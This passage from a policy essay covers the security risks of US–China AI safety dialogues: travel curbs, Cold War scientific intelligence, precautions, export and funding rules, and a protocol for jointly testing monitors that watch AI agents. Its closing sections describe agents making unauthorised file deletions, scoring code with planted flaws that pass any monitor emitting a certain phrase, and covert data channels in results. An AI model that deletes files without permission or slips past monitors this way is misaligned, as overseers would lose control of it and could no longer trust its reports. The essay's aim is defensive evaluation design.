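The limits were stricter by the following year. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before any trip abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority. Some engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

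New national rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Beijing planned to extend the curbs to more people over time, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

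The limits had grown by the autumn of 2026. The September rules are public, but the reports about AI staff and their families rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know how many people are affected. Chinese officials worry about careless disclosures at meetings, but they also fear losing talent and whole companies, particularly after Meta bought Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

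As a result, an engineer from a leading Chinese laboratory is now harder to meet at safety exchanges in Geneva or London than a professor of international relations. Officials who approve trips can also tell travellers what not to discuss. Meetings in China avoid the travel problem. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS that she took part in several "very substantive" meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. But the MSS can watch a meeting in Beijing much more easily than one in Geneva.

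### Which side has more to lose

American laboratories are ahead, so they probably have more technical secrets to lose. A Chinese developer who learns an unpublished American training method can catch up faster. An American company that hears how a rival trained a weaker model may already have a better method. But Chinese engineers with fewer advanced chips have had more reason to look for methods that need less computing power, which an American laboratory would find useful.

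Western governments learn more than China does from these meetings when the subject is government policy. American companies publish safety policies, former officials testify to Congress, and newspapers report arguments inside the White House, so a Chinese analyst can follow most of this without meeting anyone. Chinese ministries do much more of their arguing in private. A Chinese adviser who mentions that two of them disagree about testing new models may tell an American something that no public document contains. The guest list can also suggest which institutions Beijing trusts with AI safety.

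Expected lead lost can also be calculated for what Chinese participants reveal. In the invented example of the engineer who might reveal a training method, the expected loss to the United States was about nine days. If a Chinese adviser has a 20 percent chance of explaining a dispute that American analysts would have needed a year to piece together, the expected saving is about 73 days. The larger figure doesn't mean the United States comes out ahead, because a day's lead in training models is not worth the same as a day's notice of a quarrel between ministries.

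The argument from closed institutions also has a weakness, because a Tsinghua professor may not know what the ministries are arguing about, and one who does probably has years of practice in keeping it confidential. Still, the two tendencies suggest that a policy dialogue between scholars and former officials favours Washington more than a meeting between laboratory engineers does.

American intelligence specialists had a similar argument about the Soviet Union in the CIA's journal. Amos Wylie complained that visiting Soviet scientists were almost always dedicated Communists who followed a prearranged collection plan, with the coercive power of the state behind them. In *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, McGrath granted that some of these criticisms were well aimed but defended the exchanges, which the summary printed above his reply described as "some slight scientific advantage sacrificed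 to broader aims."

Wylie complained about organisation, which would matter even if both sides had equally good secrets. A state that can direct its scientists and question them afterwards will learn more from the same conversation than one whose scientists go home and tell nobody. Chinese participants may have to answer if an intelligence officer asks. The American government could narrow the gap by questioning its own scientists more systematically, as it did in the Cold War.

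### How the CIA used travelling scientists

In *The Collection of Scientific Intelligence from Overt Sources Aboard*, a memo to the State Department, the CIA said it would prefer its Contact Division to brief scientists and engineers before they went abroad and debrief them when they came back. It also wanted the department's science attachés, scientists posted to embassies, to leave with specific intelligence requirements, and it suggested that the department consult it about whom to appoint as attachés.

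Such attachés mixed easily with foreign scientists. Jeffries Wyman's job as attaché in Paris in 1954 was to get to know local researchers and their work and to represent the United States at conferences and informal gatherings, according to Distillations' *Spying in Plain Sight* (2020). A physicist talking to an attaché at one of these gatherings could not have told whether the attaché was making friends for American science, working through a list of questions, or both.

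The CIA was interested in visits to the Soviet Union before there was an official exchange programme. Several American scientists who received private invitations were already sources for its Contact Division, according to an internal history that the agency released in 2008. The division's chief saw a unique opportunity to collect intelligence on the agency's main target.

The scientists had a more personal worry, that people at home would hold the trip against them. Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist crusade was recent, and *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* connects it with a deeper public suspicion of intellectuals. The division's chief therefore asked the government to endorse such visits in a policy statement, so that the travellers would not be stigmatised. In June 1956 President Eisenhower approved a policy authorising East-West exchanges. Intelligence staff remained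 involved. Coriden's *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits*, an article that was secret at the time, compared ways of controlling the visits from the intelligence point of view.

Many scientists of Chinese descent in the United States now face a similar stigma and fear that contact with China will make them suspects. Official approval would probably reassure some of them too. But in the 1950s, the officials who wanted to protect the travellers also wanted to use them.

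### What it costs to use scientists as sources

There seems to be no public account of how often American agencies debrief people who attend AI safety dialogues today. Officials probably ask them some questions, and much of what attendees could report is harmless. Edelman and Hass, for example, gave their impressions of the Chinese side in a public podcast.

Giving a scientist questions to pursue at a meeting is more serious than asking for impressions afterwards. A researcher who goes to Shanghai with questions from an intelligence agency is a non-traditional collector too. If American agencies did this regularly, their warnings about Chinese scientists would apply equally to American ones.

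A small amount of it could affect a whole dialogue. Suppose 20 Western participants attend, and each has a 5 percent chance of carrying questions from an agency, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A Chinese participant who can't tell which of 20 guests might be reporting to a Western government has to be careful with all of them. Western participants who wonder about the Chinese delegation face the same problem.

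How much this matters depends on whether the meetings rely on mutual interest or on trust. Edelman says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue rests on mutual interest, because the two governments don't trust each other anyway. On that view, experienced participants already assume that some of what they say will reach an intelligence service, and the meetings continue anyway. Beran, whose organisation runs several track II dialogues, told KPBS that both sides need confidence that they have "a safe space to talk". Both are probably right. Mutual interest may be enough to get people to Geneva, but the most valuable remarks tend to come from people who trust the listener not to name them when repeating what they said.

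The Chinese participants take the greater personal risk. The MSS rewards people who report foreign approaches and arrests those who sell secrets, so a nervous scientist has good reason to report even an innocent question. If an American official repeats something said privately in Shanghai, Chinese investigators have a list of perhaps 20 local participants who could have said it, and they may suspect the wrong one. Under the September rules, the authorities could stop someone they consider a danger to technological security from travelling, and the dialogue would lose one of the people most willing to speak openly.

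Western visitors to China face some of the same danger. A scientist who asks questions there for an intelligence agency risks arrest, and discovery would also put uninvolved colleagues under suspicion. Their Chinese hosts would then have to explain the invitation to the MSS.

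## Precautions and what they cost the exchange

Organisers and participants can reduce these dangers without cancelling the meeting. Some precautions require only money and time, while others make the dialogue less useful.

### Before anyone travels

Limiting the agenda keeps the formal sessions on subjects, such as red lines, where a detailed answer would not help anyone build a stronger model. This mainly reduces the transfer of know-how. For the official talks, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a narrow exchange of best practices on shared technical dangers, with no access to American models. Ruling out access is probably more useful than any list of approved topics, because nobody can probe an unreleased model they cannot use. But an agenda does not control what people ask over dinner, and an intelligence collector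 can still learn who attends.

Under a public-information-only rule, participants discuss only what an outsider could already read. This reduces both capability disclosure and know-how transfer, provided that participants remember which facts are public. Someone who works with unpublished results every day may forget. The rule also greatly limits the dialogue. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that track II talks include emerging or novel approaches to safety, and the newest ideas are often unpublished. A partial solution is for a researcher to put a short paper online a week before the meeting, so that everyone can discuss it in detail and the employer has had a chance to object.

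The choice of participants can protect more than either rule, since people cannot reveal what they do not know. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, suggest selecting people who are likely to respect a ban on technical specifics. Organisers might also leave out researchers who work directly on making the most advanced models more capable, but the meeting would then lose some of the people who best understand how those models behave. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) instead recommends bringing more scientists and technical experts into track 1.5 and track II talks. MacCarthy and Schonander add that the official 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled because political and technical counterparts did not match. One compromise is to invite safety researchers who have no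 access to unreleased models.

Organisers of a series must also decide how often to change the guest list. Guest and colleagues point out that new participants create more relationships, while repeated meetings create stronger ones. A collector could use either, because a changing list reveals more names and a stable one gives more time to get to know each person.

Employers can review slides before the trip. GE would probably have stopped David Zheng's talk in Nanjing if it had seen the engine details in his slides. A review reduces know-how transfer through prepared material, and a good reviewer may also notice a chart that hints at an unreleased model, but it does not cover the question session or the dinner. The greatest benefit of a review may be that the employer learns of the invitation. NCSC's *Protecting Your Institution*, a short guide for research administrators, lists two warning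 signs that a reviewer can check for: unsolicited offers of paid conference trips abroad, and invitations to foreign programmes that come without a written agreement. Reviews also cause delays, and a reviewer who is not a scientist may delete whatever looks unfamiliar.

### On the trip and afterwards

A briefing prepares participants for elicitation, though it does not protect their laptops. ODNI advises researchers to take security training and avoid "oversharing" at conferences. This is hard without practice, so a good briefing would rehearse likely questions. If an engineer answers "no" when the laboratory has no unreleased hacking model, and "I can't discuss that" when it has one, the refusal gives away the answer. The engineer should decline to discuss any unreleased model, even when the true answer is a harmless no. This reduces both disclosure and know-how transfer, but it also makes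 the engineer less interesting to talk to.

A clean device is a laptop that holds only the presentation and cannot reach the employer's network. Technicians erase it after the trip. Xu Yanjun's colleagues would have found little to copy from such a laptop in a hotel room. Phones are harder to keep clean because people want their messages and contacts with them, and a collector can use a contact list to choose whom to approach next. Clean devices don't reduce the risks of conversation, but they don't restrict it either, so there is little reason to travel without one.

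A meeting in a third country gives the Chinese authorities fewer opportunities to search rooms, monitor networks or detain a visitor. Guest and colleagues recommend neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland so that neither side appears to control the event. Spies can travel to third countries too, as Xu did, and Beijing's travel limits may keep some Chinese engineers away. A video call avoids the risks of hotels and dinners, but anyone on it can record it, and the participants are unlikely to get to know each other.

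After the meeting, participants can report odd requests to their employer or, in the United States, to the FBI. Reporting is the best protection against a later approach, though it cannot undo a disclosure. It works better if one person, such as the organiser, collects the reports. A visitor who asks one engineer how many chips a laboratory uses may just be curious, but if five people report the same question from that visitor, the organiser can see a pattern that none of them could have noticed alone.

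Because some scientists of Chinese descent fear that reporting will make them suspects, the instructions should describe the requests to report, such as an offer of money for unpublished details or a suggestion to move to a private account, rather than nationalities. A reminder six months later would also be sensible, because some approaches come long after people have forgotten the briefing.

### Where good dialogue and good security conflict

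Guest and colleagues based their guide partly on the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons, and partly on handbooks for unofficial diplomacy. They want participants to share meals and excursions, because people who trust each other talk more productively and can work together afterwards. But the same excursion also gives an intelligence collector several unsupervised hours to find out who is lonely, ambitious or badly paid.

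The guide also recommends technical discussion, on the grounds that scientists cooperate more easily on a problem with a right answer than on politics. But it advises organisers to forbid technical details that could make AI more capable, and acknowledges that these may be hard to separate from the rest of the discussion.

Guest and colleagues think the danger is easy to overstate, because researchers who want to share such an insight can already publish it, and those who think sharing is wrong will presumably stay silent at a dialogue too. The first point is convincing, but the second overlooks elicitation, which works on people who mean to stay silent.

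The guide recommends the Chatham House rule for confidentiality, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule encourages candour but offers little protection against a collector, who mostly wants the content and can break the rule in private. A strict reading could also stop an engineer from telling an employer who asked a suspicious question. Organisers can solve this by announcing at the start that any participant, Chinese or Western, may report a suspicious request to their employer or government and name the person who made it.

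Guest and colleagues are less sure about hiding who attends. Secrecy can protect participants from political attacks at home, but organisers probably could not keep the names from governments, and Guest and colleagues do not think they should try. They suggest, as one option, publishing only some of the names. This works fairly well for security, because organisers could name the senior academics, who give the event credibility, and withhold the names of laboratory engineers. Recruiters and hackers without access to the full list would then not find the engineers' names on a website.

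Organisers can also compromise by keeping the dinners but seating people in groups of six or eight, and by setting up a shared mailing list so that nobody has to hand out a private address. They could give participants a technical problem to solve together on an open-weight model. The scientists would learn how their counterparts think, and any failures they discussed would be in a model anyone can download.

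These precautions don't stop two people who like each other from going for a walk and talking alone. If organisers forbid such walks, they will probably lose the frank remarks that make the meeting worth holding. The walk is worth the risk for most professors, but it may not be for an engineer who knows what the next model can do.

### What export law allows

American export law restricts what people may tell foreigners as well as what they may ship. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen who is not a permanent US resident can count as an export to China, whether the conversation takes place in California or Singapore.

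The regulations do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research. Fundamental research is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or security reasons. A professor can therefore explain a published safety paper to anyone. A company engineer's unpublished work usually does not qualify, because the company restricts its release. Presenting a result at a conference that any interested person can attend counts as publishing it, but mentioning it at an invitation-only dialogue does not.

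Scientists appear to need no licence to share much of their unpublished knowledge about training AI with an ordinary Chinese university, since the strictest controls concern advanced chips. Trade-secret law and their confidentiality agreements still apply. Different licensing rules apply if the listener works for an organisation on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy.

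A dialogue host can end up on the US Entity List, as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) did. In 2023 Guest and colleagues described BAAI as a quasi-government organisation, funded by the central government and the city of Beijing, and among the leading developers of advanced models. In March 2024 it helped to host the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A year later the Commerce Department listed it on the grounds that its work supported the Chinese military, and BAAI protested.

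An American scientist can still discuss a published paper with BAAI's staff. But anyone who gives BAAI equipment, software or unpublished technology that falls under the regulations now needs a licence, even for items that an unlisted Chinese university could receive without one. The scientists who met there in 2024 did not break this rule, because it did not yet apply to BAAI. Organisers therefore need to check the list before every meeting.

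### Funding rules and bills

Placing an organization on the Entity List restricts exports to it but does not in itself restrict joint research. The US government keeps several such lists under different laws and with different legal effects, but UCSF notes that agencies can use them to set further limits on the research they fund. Some of these limits cover fundamental research that export law does not restrict.

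The Defense Department's ban already applies. According to the Association of American Universities, the defence act for 2025 barred the department from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed institutions, and the act for 2026 extended the restrictions. Washburn (2026), in *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities*, told researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln to end such collaborations immediately on projects the department funds.

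The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a similar ban on 8 July 2026. It covers 12 lists, according to Ohio State University. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that it replaces case-by-case approval. NSF planned to introduce the ban in the fiscal year beginning 1 October, but Washburn wrote in September that NSF was already applying parts of it.

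The NSF ban extends to employees of listed organisations. Senior researchers on a grant may not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept research support from one, and they must certify this when they apply. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns that a false certification could lead to investigations and damages. NSF has not defined "collaboration", so the law firm advises universities to check joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. Neither Steptoe nor Ohio State University mentions an exemption for safety research.

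A dialogue that a private foundation pays for should fall outside these rules, as long as nobody uses grant money to attend. Guest and colleagues recommended non-partisan foundation money so that neither side would suspect bias, and it now has this second advantage. Joint papers are more exposed to the rules. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American work on the subject has no foreign co-author. Universities that fear penalties may also discourage work with unlisted Chinese partners, even though the rules still permit it.

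The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), a bill Senator Banks introduced in Congress in May, would extend the ban to all federal research awards. It counts co-authorship, visiting posts and access to datasets or software as collaboration, and has no exemption for AI safety. An agency head could grant a waiver if national security required it, or if a clearly defined purpose could not reasonably be achieved without the foreign partner. A joint safety test might meet the second condition, since it requires a partner. But the agency would have to justify each waiver to Congress within 30 days, which few officials would welcome. The House version has a very similar prohibition. Neither version seems to have become law by late November 2026.

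The annual defence bill may be a quicker route, since earlier limits became law that way. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Lawmakers hoped to finish the bill by the end of 2026 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The China dispute Kasanmascheff describes is about chip exports rather than joint research.

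### Joint work that needs little disclosure

Scientists can also design joint work so that neither side has to hand over much. For example, they can develop verification tools in public and exchange nothing in private, but then people who want to defeat the tools can read the code too.

Another way is to agree on a test and run it separately. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each have a monitor, a program that watches an AI agent and raises an alarm. They want to know how often their monitors notice an agent deleting files without permission. They could proceed as follows:

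1. The institutes write a protocol using only published methods. It defines a forbidden deletion and explains how to score an alarm.
2. An institute in Singapore records 1,000 sessions of an open-weight agent at work, 100 of which include a forbidden deletion. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the recordings, and keeps the sessions secret until the day of the test.
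3. Programmers from both countries write the testing software in public. They pay outsiders who find flaws, and each institute's security staff also check the code.
4. Each institute runs the test on its own monitor, using a computer that has no network connection and holds no other secrets.
5. A staff member reads two figures from the screen, the share of deletions the monitor caught and the share of harmless sessions that set off an alarm. The staff member rounds both to the nearest 5 percent and sends them to the other institute.

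The rounding guards against software that a hostile partner has written to hide a secret, such as part of the monitor's code, in the results. If the institutes exchanged a file with a score for each session to six decimal places, each score could carry about 20 bits of hidden data, and the whole file about 2.5 kilobytes, enough for a page of text. Two rounded percentages have only 21 × 21 = 441 possible combinations, so they can carry less than nine bits.

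Public development makes it more likely that someone will find the flaw, but does not guarantee it. If five reviewers each had a 30 percent chance of spotting it, independently of the others, the chance that all five would miss it is:

0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

The true figure could be higher, because a skilled programmer would hide the flaw where reviewers rarely look. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool, after noticing that his logins took about half a second longer than usual. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and winning the maintainer's trust. A hostile partner in a joint safety project could do the same, and a formal introduction would make that trust easier to win.

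A hidden flaw in the scoring program could also falsify the result, for example by passing any monitor whose output contains a certain phrase. To catch such flaws, each institute can write its own scoring program from the protocol and compare the two on practice data. This doesn't prevent an institute from inventing its figures or testing a better monitor than the one it normally uses. Even an honest result could help a rival by revealing, for example, that a monitor catches only 60 percent of deletions, so the institutes should test monitors whose performance they would be willing to publish.

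A secured computing environment would make it harder for the institutes to invent figures. Each institute would load its monitor in encrypted form onto a computer run by a third party, and only the totals would leave the machine. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations suggesting that such an environment can keep test data private. Both institutes would still have to trust the maker of the chips, which may be difficult if the maker is American or Chinese. The method suits released models best, because testing an unreleased model would require moving its weights off the developer's own computers, which would expose far more than sharing two rounded percentages.

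American rules on computing power could also apply. Kasanmascheff reports that since 19 November 2026, an overseas data centre may need a licence if it starts using advanced chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. A test that takes an afternoon may be too small to count, but the organisers would want a lawyer to confirm that before a Chinese company took part.
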